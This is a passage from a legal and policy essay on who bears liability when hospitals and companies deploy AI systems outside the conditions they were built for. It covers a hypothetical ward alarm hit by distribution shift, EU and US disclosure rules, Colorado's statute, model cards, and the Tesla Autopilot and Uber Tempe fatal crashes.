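The figures for the large hospital show that the worry can be serious. Suppose a sound alarm prevents 10 injuries a year, and one with a shortfall prevents 5. An untested alarm then prevents 9 on average. If testing delays the alarm by three months, about 2.25 injuries that it would have prevented can be expected to occur. They would cost $900,000, nearly three times the expected saving from the test. A court that counted only the $60,000 and ignored the delay would find the hospital negligent for using the alarm untested, even though that decision was sensible.

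But testing need not cause that delay. The hospital can run the alarm on old records before the planned starting date, or introduce it on a few wards while the test continues and tell nurses to watch patients as closely as before, even when the alarm is silent. Delay is therefore a reason to avoid slow tests of very useful systems, but it does little to excuse a hospital that never considered a quick one. The argument is also much weaker when the benefit is uncertain, as it often is for an alarm that nobody has tested on local patients.

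Hindsight is the hardest problem to remove. Once the family's expert has explained the order times, the fault seems obvious, and jurors may overestimate how easily the hospital could have found it. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in a 1995 experiment about flood precautions. Three-quarters of the participants who judged the risk beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify more precautions. Most of those who judged after a flood found it negligent not to have taken them. Instructions designed to correct the bias made no significant difference.

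A court can reduce the danger by looking for evidence from before the accident. In The T.J. Hooper, four other tows had headed for shelter because of a forecast milder than the one the two tugs missed. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence of what impartial experts thought at the time. For the district hospital, similar evidence would include what comparable hospitals were testing when it bought the alarm, what the vendor's manual recommended, and whether anyone on the hospital's staff had asked for a test.

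The family's case should also depend on the test the hospital omitted, not on the cause the expert found later. The hospital could have foreseen that a new alarm might miss more patients than advertised without suspecting the order times. Hindsight can still distort the estimate of how likely that was. A hospital can protect itself by recording, before it switches the alarm on, what it checked, what it decided not to check and why, so that a jury can judge its reasons as they stood at the time.

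## What developers must disclose and deployers must read

The easiest check a hospital can record is a comparison of its own patients with the developer's description of the training data. It can do this only if the developer supplied a description and somebody at the hospital read it. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written many rules about supplying this information and fewer about reading it. In 2026 they postponed or narrowed several rules of both kinds.

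### The AI Act's chain of duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers and many that are medical devices. Under Article 13, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. "When appropriate", they must also describe performance for particular groups and give relevant information about the training data.

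The clause on accuracy is the most useful against distribution shift. A lower rate of deterioration is a foreseeable circumstance, since any developer can work out how it would change the share of alarms that are correct. The clause on training data is weaker, because the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate.

Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, assign trained and competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. It does not explicitly require deployers to read the instructions, but they must do so to follow them. To the extent that a deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

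The district hospital controls how its laboratory software records order times, so it would probably breach this duty if the software recorded every order as a morning one. The hospital does not control its patients' ages, but if the instructions limited the alarm to patients under 80, using it on an 86-year-old would breach the instructions rather than this duty. Under a concept shift, the hospital might breach neither, because the readings can be accurate and relevant even though their link to the outcome has changed, and only monitoring would reveal that change.

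A deployer with "reason to consider" that the system may endanger people, even when used as instructed, must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. On its own, this rule would resemble the Čelebići test, which lets a commander escape blame if he never arranged to receive reports. The duty to monitor mostly removes that excuse, because a hospital that kept no figures could claim it had no reason for concern only by admitting that it had failed to monitor.

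Article 26 does not require deployers to test a system on their own labelled cases before using it, but a developer can create that duty by writing a local test into the instructions. Local testing would be good advice for many hospitals, but requiring it would also let developers pass the work on to clinics that could never collect enough cases.

### When the European duties begin

Articles 13 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards were late and that national authorities were not ready. The ward alarm probably falls under the later date.

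Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. Suppose the developer sells its first copy of the alarm in June 2028 and never significantly changes the design. A private hospital that buys another copy in 2031 then has no right to Article 13 instructions and no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, so it continues even if a change in the patients makes the alarm much less accurate.

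Developers of medical devices may also have fewer obligations. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit Articles 9 to 15 in those areas. That range includes Article 13 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to follow the instructions, but device law might determine what the instructions contain.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies. From February 2025 it required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they need only take measures to "support the development" of it, without having to guarantee any particular level. The legislators thought the stricter version was too heavy a burden, especially for smaller companies. The measures must still take account of the setting and the people the system affects, so a general course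 on chatbots would be a poor way to prepare nurses for an alarm that is usually false.

The same amendments removed one obstacle to checking subgroups. Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, provided they follow a list of safeguards. The European Union stated that this creates no obligation to look for bias.

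### Compensation under European law

Regulators enforce the AI Act through fines, and the Act gives an injured patient no claim for compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. A patient suing the deployer of a high-risk system would have had to prove fault, for example that the deployer had ignored the instructions or had used input data under its control that were irrelevant to the system's purpose. She would also have had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the harm. If she proved both, and the fault had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did unless the deployer proved otherwise.

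This presumption concerned causation, not knowledge, but it could have decided the case of the 86-year-old woman. Under the ordinary rule, her family narrowly fails to prove causation if the wrong order times reduced the alarm's sensitivity to 60%. The proposal required only that an influence be "reasonably likely", so the hospital might have had to prove that the alarm would not have sounded anyway. The hospital could still have argued that its data were relevant, because the model used order times and the hospital's only error was recording them wrongly.

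The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Patients who sue a hospital therefore still depend on national negligence law.

EU member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable uses, so a manual that failed to mention a foreseeable loss of accuracy could count against the developer. But the directive's recitals state that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning that "performance may vary" would not by itself protect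 the developer of an unsafe alarm from liability.

A hospital that only uses the alarm is not liable under the directive. It can become liable if it substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back into service, because it then counts as a manufacturer. Retraining the alarm on local patients might count as a substantial modification if it increased the risk in a way the developer had not foreseen. A hospital that tries to correct a distribution shift could therefore take on more liability than one that ignores the shift. The hospital should get the developer's written agreement before retraining.

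The developer cannot reduce what it owes a patient by showing that the hospital was also careless, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital. Many patients will therefore find it easier to sue the developer, and the directive puts little direct pressure on hospitals to read the manual.

### Federal rules for American hospitals

A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper checklists as well as learned systems. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024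 regulations behind this rule so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but it did not remove the duty to examine tools for the listed characteristics.

When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule, it said that in judging a hospital's efforts it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A developer's disclosure therefore increases what the department can expect of a hospital.

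The rule covers only part of distribution shift. The district hospital would have to find out whether its alarm uses age, but not whether it uses the time of a laboratory order. The duty to identify also would not cover a tool that ignores age but works badly on older patients, although the general ban on discrimination might.

Since January 2025, a second federal rule has required companies that supply certified health-record software to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive model they supply with it. These include who was in the training data and who was excluded, how representative the data were, and how relevant they are to the setting where hospitals will use the model. The company must also describe any validation by outsiders, but it can mark that information as unavailable if it has nothing to report.

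The duty does not cover models that a hospital builds itself or buys elsewhere, which many American hospitals use. For these, the record software only has to provide a place to enter the information. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement, so a hospital that wants these descriptions should make them a term of its contracts.

This rule never required a hospital to open the descriptions, but their existence could still affect a negligence claim. If the alarm's information page shows that nobody has validated the alarm at another hospital, and any manager can open that page, the hospital has reason to know what it contains, much like the colonel with an unread report on his desk.

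### Colorado's rewritten statute

Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty of care on deployers. Its 2024 statute would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care and would have mandated yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The statute never took effect, and its replacement contains neither requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

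Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. From 1 January 2027, a developer must tell deployers what the software is for, what categories of data it was trained on "to the extent known", and what its known limitations are. The developer must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review.

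A category can be as broad as "employment records", which doesn't identify the region or years the records came from. Developers must also disclose only "known" limitations, so one that never tested its hiring software on older applicants has none to report for that group. The statute is stricter about updates, requiring developers to report those that they know "or reasonably should know" are likely to materially affect performance.

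Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If someone gets a bad result, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the system's material limitations, and must not default to the system's output. The duty to read therefore falls mainly on the reviewer, after somebody has already lost a job or a loan. The statute does not require deployers to test or monitor anything.

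If someone sues for discrimination under Colorado law, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. Suppose a hospital uses hiring software as intended, the software unfairly rejects older applicants, and the damages are $500,000. If the court finds the developer 60% at fault, the developer's share is $300,000 and the hospital's is $200,000.

A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. Any one of these is enough, so a cautiously worded manual would not protect a developer whose sales staff promised more. The statute also voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer that made the required disclosures and whose customer put the system to a use outside those categories.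 A hospital therefore cannot skip the documentation and rely on the vendor to pay. These rules apply only to discrimination claims, so a claim over a missed alarm would fall under ordinary negligence law.

The disclosure rules would not cover the alarm. The Colorado General Assembly exempted federally regulated medical devices and most uses by health-care providers covered by the federal health privacy law. Patients receive only a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies. Hiring is not exempt, so a Colorado hospital must tell a rejected job applicant more about its hiring software than it tells a patient about the alarm on the ward.

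There is still some uncertainty about when and how the statute will operate. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the statute. The Federal Trade Commission has also suggested, in a proposed policy statement, that federal law may override it (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*). As of 20 November, the start date was still 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

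California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day and give companies a different reason to know their systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules by having reviewers who understand the system and don't simply approve its output.

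The table shows what each rule requires of the deployer.

| Rule | When it applies | Reading | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in order to follow the instructions | Only if the instructions require it | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Now | Support for staff literacy, with no set level | No | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | No | No | No |
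| US health anti-discrimination rule | Since May 2025 | Enough to identify tools that use protected characteristics | Not expressly | Continuing efforts to identify such tools |
| US rule on certified health software | Since January 2025, with removal proposed | No | No | No |
| Colorado statute | From January 2027 | By the person who reviews a decision | No | No |

### Model cards and datasheets

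Developers began documenting their models before any of these laws existed. In a 2019 paper, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a document of a page or two that accompanies a trained model. It covers the model's intended uses, the data used to train and evaluate it, its performance for different groups and conditions, and any ethical concerns or warnings. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to describe the training data fully, but ask for at least its distribution across the relevant groups.

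A datasheet describes a dataset instead of a model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 and listed questions about why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. A datasheet is more likely than a model card to reveal something like the order times, because its questions cover the collection process and known sources of error. But its author would still have to realise that order times were worth mentioning.

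Public documentation is often much less complete than these templates. In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Lin and colleagues examined the official summaries of 691 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by 2023. About 53% of the summaries did not give the size of the training sample, and more than 95% gave no demographic information. Another 2025 study, in npj Digital Medicine, scored 1,012 devices on 17 items of information about the model and its testing, and the average score was 3.3. Manufacturers may give customers more than they publish, but a hospital comparing products before contacting any vendor would usually have very little information to compare.

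Information about general-purpose models is also scarce. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates large AI developers on what they disclose, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Some of the criteria had changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

### What clinicians can do with the information

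Even full documentation is useful only to someone who can interpret it. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed American oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023 and received 204 replies, a response rate of 52.7%. Of those who replied, 76.5% (156) agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% (57) were confident that they could tell how representative a model's training data were. At least 99 oncologists therefore accepted the responsibility without feeling able to judge the data.

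The survey measured how confident doctors felt, and some of the 57 may have misjudged their own skill. Doctors at academic hospitals had 2.7 times the odds of feeling confident, but were no more likely than others to accept the responsibility. Doctors at hospitals like the district hospital, where the data are more likely to differ from a model's training data, may therefore feel least able to notice the difference. One likely reason is lack of training. More than half of respondents had no training in AI, and three-quarters did not know where to get suitable training.

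The doctors were also reluctant to take the blame. About 91% thought developers should be responsible for legal problems arising from medical AI, while 47% named physicians and 43% named hospitals. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews about a model that predicts postpartum depression. Health professionals wanted representative training data, but interviewees disagreed about who should answer for the model's mistakes. One patient assumed that any prediction in her patient portal must be accurate for her. If her hospital had trusted the vendor in the same way, nobody would have checked whether the model was accurate for patients like her.

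*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the people in the training data. For this they needed to know where the data came from, how many patients there were, how common each type of patient was, and whom the developer had left out. One clinician gave the example of a model that does not apply to pregnant women or to people with a body mass index over 30, a restriction that a doctor can easily forget during a busy day.

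Some of the information the clinicians asked for could mislead them. One wanted to know how many patients the model was trained on, to estimate how good it was. A large number makes estimates more precise for patients like those in the data, but a million records from teaching hospitals would not show how the alarm performs in a district hospital that records its order times differently. Their other requests would help more. Several distrusted the AUROC because it is a single score, and wanted the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold they would actually use, which a hospital needs to work out what share of its own alarms would be correct.

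The interviewers showed everyone three ways of documenting the same model. Participants liked the model card least and preferred the first page of Model Facts, a format based on the fact boxes that explain drugs' benefits and risks, but that page left out the number of training patients and the criteria for including them. A checklist for scientific papers, TRIPOD-AI, had those details but was long and technical. The AI experts also criticised how developers fill in such forms, because the warnings are often vague and a developer without clinical training may not know which limitations matter.

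Many of the clinicians said that they or their colleagues had no time to read about a model. Eight of the 18 who declined to be interviewed also said they lacked time. All the participants worked in specialist or academic centres, and volunteers are probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. If even they won't read the documentation, a duty that depends on every doctor reading it will fail.

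Some of the AI experts suggested that the software should block predictions for patients outside its intended group, or at least show a warning. Clinicians disagreed about this. One pointed out that a fit 72-year-old may be healthier than a frail person in their sixties, so a strict age limit would sometimes exclude the wrong patient. Others expected their colleagues to ignore another pop-up. Mingels and colleagues recommend putting a short summary in the software, with more detail for those who want it. A hospital could also assign one trained person to read the full documentation and tell the wards about the few limitations that affect them.

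### Trade secrets and the option to decline

Developers often have legitimate reasons to keep details of their training data secret. Good medical data are expensive to collect and label, and a competitor could save money by learning which sources worked best. The hospitals that supplied the records may also have required confidentiality. Colorado's statute therefore lets developers protect trade secrets, but a developer must tell the deployer when it withholds something the deployer needs for its own disclosures.

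Most of the information a deployer needs to spot a distribution shift is less sensitive than the data. Nobody could rebuild the alarm from the ages of the training patients, the types of hospital, the years covered, the laboratory equipment and the rate of deterioration. The list of inputs is a harder case, because choosing them well may have taken years of work. But the district hospital would have learned from the list that the alarm relied on order times. A hospital could offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or ask an independent expert to compare the two sets of records and report only the differences that matter.

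If the developer still refuses to describe its data, the hospital has to decide how much to infer from the refusal. Suppose 20% of alarms would fall seriously short at a hospital like this one. Suppose also that the developers of those alarms refuse 40% of the time, and other developers refuse 10% of the time. Out of 100 alarms, 8 of the 20 that would fall short and 8 of the other 80 would then come with a refusal, so a refusal raises the chance of a serious shortfall from 20% to 50%.

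For the large hospital in the earlier example, an untested alarm would then be worth using only if a sound one would prevent more than 2.5 injuries a year, up from 1. These figures are invented. If every developer refuses as company policy, a refusal is not evidence about the product, and the chance stays at 20%. A hospital can get some idea of whether this is the case by asking several vendors.

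A refusal is not always a good reason to decline the product, because a hospital can validate the alarm locally without knowing the training data. If it can test the alarm silently on enough of its own patients, it may learn more than it would from any description of that data. Declining could also lead to deaths that the alarm would have prevented, and it may be impractical if the vendor also supplies the hospital's record system, as is common in the United States. A hospital in that position has more bargaining power if it negotiates jointly with others that use the same system.

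The argument for declining is much stronger when the hospital cannot run a useful test, either because it has too few patients or because the contract forbids testing. The hospital knows that the developer is withholding facts that affect patients' safety, and it has no other way to discover them. If it switches the alarm on anyway and a patient dies, it can hardly claim it had no reason to ask. A hospital might reasonably accept that risk for appointment-scheduling software, but it should decline an alarm that nurses rely on to identify dying patients unless it has strong evidence from similar hospitals that the alarm works.

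## Driving automation used outside its intended conditions

A hospital can decline to buy an alarm if it cannot learn the alarm's limits. Some companies have known a limit of their driving software and still seen people use it beyond that limit. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, the company had only made the car, while in a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, the company operated the car and employed the person behind the wheel.

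### The operational design domain

In the road industry, a driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as particular types of road, areas, weather or times of day. An ODD might be divided highways in dry weather, or a set of mapped streets in one city.

How strictly a system's operational design domain (ODD) limits its use depends on the level of automation, which the engineering body SAE International ranks from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. SAE's guidance lets the driver decide when to switch the system on, so the ODD is only advice unless the manufacturer enforces it in software, for example by geofencing, which disables the system outside approved locations. At Level 4, the system drives without supervision inside its ODD and must bring the car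 to a safe stop if it leaves that domain.

An operational design domain (ODD) can include conditions that are rare in the training data, so a car can meet an unfamiliar case without leaving its ODD. For example, a company can include a city's streets in the ODD even if its training data contain few people crossing them at night.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of Level 2 features that control the car's speed and keep it in its lane. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph away from highways, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo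 was severely injured.

The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee accepted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at the speed he was driving. The car's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not brake or sound an alert.

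In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that these detections came from a "shadow mode" that only collects data for future features, and that emergency braking systems in 2019 were meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. On that account, the car did not stop because Tesla had not designed it to stop there, rather than because the scene was unlike the training data. The case is therefore mainly about use outside intended conditions and only indirectly about distribution shift.

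Tesla warned in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Drivers could still activate it on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road where people often walk.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla as the car's manufacturer. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of their claims but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. Both were strict liability claims, but knowledge still mattered. Under Florida law a product must be reasonably safe in any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and punitive damages require conduct much worse than carelessness.

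### What Tesla knew and what the driver knew

In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that six carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Tesla, one of the six, did not respond. It says the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does regulate vehicle safety, later rejected the NTSB's advice. But the letter Tesla cites dates from 2020, so no one could have relied on it before the crash.

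Records also showed that McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. Tesla used that term for when the car switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive because the driver had ignored too many warnings to pay attention. McGee often got around the shutoff by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

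The plaintiffs also used a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. This suggests that most drivers understood the system, but 7% of a large fleet is a lot of people, and Tesla had the survey results.

Some of the other evidence is weaker proof of what Tesla knew in 2019. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop paying attention because it had a high degree of control over the car but only weak checks on drivers. Tesla objects that this finding came five years after the crash. The finding is good evidence that the danger existed, but a court that treated it as notice would be judging Tesla with hindsight.

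McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, that he was responsible for watching the road, and that the car would not stop for stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

| Fact | Tesla | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads | Wrote this in the manual | Had not read the manual |
| The driver had to watch the road | Told drivers so | Knew |
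| The car might not stop for a parked vehicle | Warned of this in the manual | Expected it to stop |
| Drivers might use Autopilot on other roads | Had the NTSB's recommendation | Did so himself |
| McGee was often inattentive | Recorded his strikeouts | Received the warnings |

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a jury could find this danger was not obvious, given the name "Autopilot" and the public claims of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. There was no evidence that McGee had heard those claims, but the test was what would be obvious to an ordinary person.

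### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict to mean the jury accepted that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive. It also says the victims' status as bystanders mattered because, in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

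The jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or reduce the award. It argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, which would cut them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. It also cited Tesla v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over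 Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The case then went to a federal appeals court. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Reducing only the punitive damages would leave the finding of liability in place.

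The case applies to deployers only by analogy, because Tesla did not choose the road or drive the car. McGee was closer to a deployer, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame.

If a delivery company had owned the car and employed McGee, it could have read the manual and would have known that its routes included roads like Card Sound Road. It might also have been able to obtain the strikeout records. It could have forbidden Autopilot on those routes and checked whether drivers obeyed, though it could not have rewritten the software. A claim over the company's own conduct would normally be for negligence, so a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have taken those precautions.

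### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber developed the driving system, deployed it and employed the people who supervised it. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around a set route in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee supervising from the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

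The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was up to 370 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and relied on the operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

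The car was within its ODD geographically, since it was on a mapped route that Uber had chosen. But the NTSB found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Jaywalking was foreseeable on that street. The city had put up four signs near the spot telling people not to cross there, and a brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby event had probably raised the number. The city had recorded no pedestrian injuries there over ten years, so someone who looked only at past accidents might have thought the street safe and missed the pedestrians they would have seen by watching it for a day.

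The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture.

Several of the findings concern what Uber knew or could easily have learned. Uber expected its experimental system to have limitations but did not adequately manage the risks they created, including the risk to people crossing between junctions. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Those systems avoided the crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulated tests, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Uber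 had also cut the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operator on every trip, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

Uber had those recordings. If they showed other operators looking at their phones, Uber had reason to know that its main safeguard was unreliable, even if no one had watched the recordings.

In 2019 a local prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as The Nation Thailand reported. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury divided the fault between Uber and its employee as the Florida jury did between Tesla and McGee. A jury could not have relied on the NTSB's findings either, because federal law bars the use of its reports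 in suits for damages.

### When other people's misuse is foreseeable

McGee and the operator in Tempe both broke clear instructions. A company can reasonably say it is not responsible for everything people do with its product, and Florida courts agree that a manufacturer is not an insurer against every foreseeable accident. Some misuse is so strange that no sensible precaution would have addressed it.

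Automation itself tends to cause inattention. People who watch a system work well for hours stop watching closely, an effect known as automation complacency. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's long distraction a typical example. A company that relies on human supervision therefore has to plan for this kind of misuse.

The means of misuse can be foreseeable too. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, Tesla owners shared ways to trick the steering wheel sensor, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. Once such methods are common knowledge, a company can hardly call a crash involving a similar object unforeseeable.

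Tesla's best argument is that McGee's conduct went well beyond ordinary inattention. He was speeding, with his foot on the accelerator, while he searched for his phone. But under Hughes, a defendant need not foresee exactly how an accident will happen, and the warning chimes were there to prevent the danger of a driver looking away while Autopilot steers.

Evidence about one user can justify a different response from evidence about users in general. The German survey gave Tesla a reason to improve its explanations for everyone, while McGee's strikeouts gave it a reason to treat him differently, for example by locking him out for longer. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a week without Autosteer after three strikeouts would have prevented the crash. A deployer often has better information about individual users than a developer does, because it knows its own staff. If a hospital's records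 show that staff on one ward silence most alarms within two seconds, the hospital has notice of the problem even if the vendor doesn't know about it.

### Warnings and technical restrictions

Tesla had warned drivers not to use Autosteer on city streets or wherever pedestrians might be present. Judge Bloom said the warnings in the manual appeared accurate and clear, and McGee had not read them. In Florida that would normally defeat a claim that a warning was inadequate. She let this claim go to the jury because the plaintiffs had evidence that the manual, which was on the car's touchscreen, was hard to use. McGee did see messages to keep his hands on the wheel, but they did not mention injury or death, and the judge regarded them more as instructions than as warnings.

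Even with a perfect warning, some people will use the system in the wrong place. If 95% of 100,000 drivers obey the warning, 5,000 do not, and some of them will endanger people who never had a chance to read it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts therefore favors a safer design over a warning when the design is reasonable and the warning would leave a significant risk. Florida's Supreme Court has declined to adopt the Restatement's test for defective design, but a Florida jury can still consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

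Tesla gave several reasons for not geofencing Autopilot. Of the more than 70 models with driver-assistance systems in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it arguably needed tighter limits. Tesla's system followed lane markings instead of maps, and restricting it to certain roads would have taken a useful aid away from careful drivers on other roads.

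The comparison with other carmakers is somewhat persuasive, but T.J. Hooper shows that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The argument about maps is less persuasive. The car already limited Autopilot to 45 mph away from highways, so it must have had some way to tell road types apart. Tesla also complained that geofencing would have reduced the data it gathered from other roads. But it could have gathered Autopilot data there only if people used Autopilot there, which makes it harder to call such use unexpected.

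The argument about careful drivers deserves more weight, because if Autosteer prevents more crashes on rural roads than it causes, banning it there would lead to more deaths. Tesla says the plaintiffs never proved that geofencing would make driving safer overall. A company that relies on this benefit should be able to produce evidence of it for the roads in question, since a good record on highways could just reflect that highways are safer.

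Causation was also hard to prove. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have dropped his phone and reached for it in any car. But they argued that he would probably have paid more attention without Autopilot. Judge Bloom thought a jury could believe this, although nobody can know what McGee would have done.

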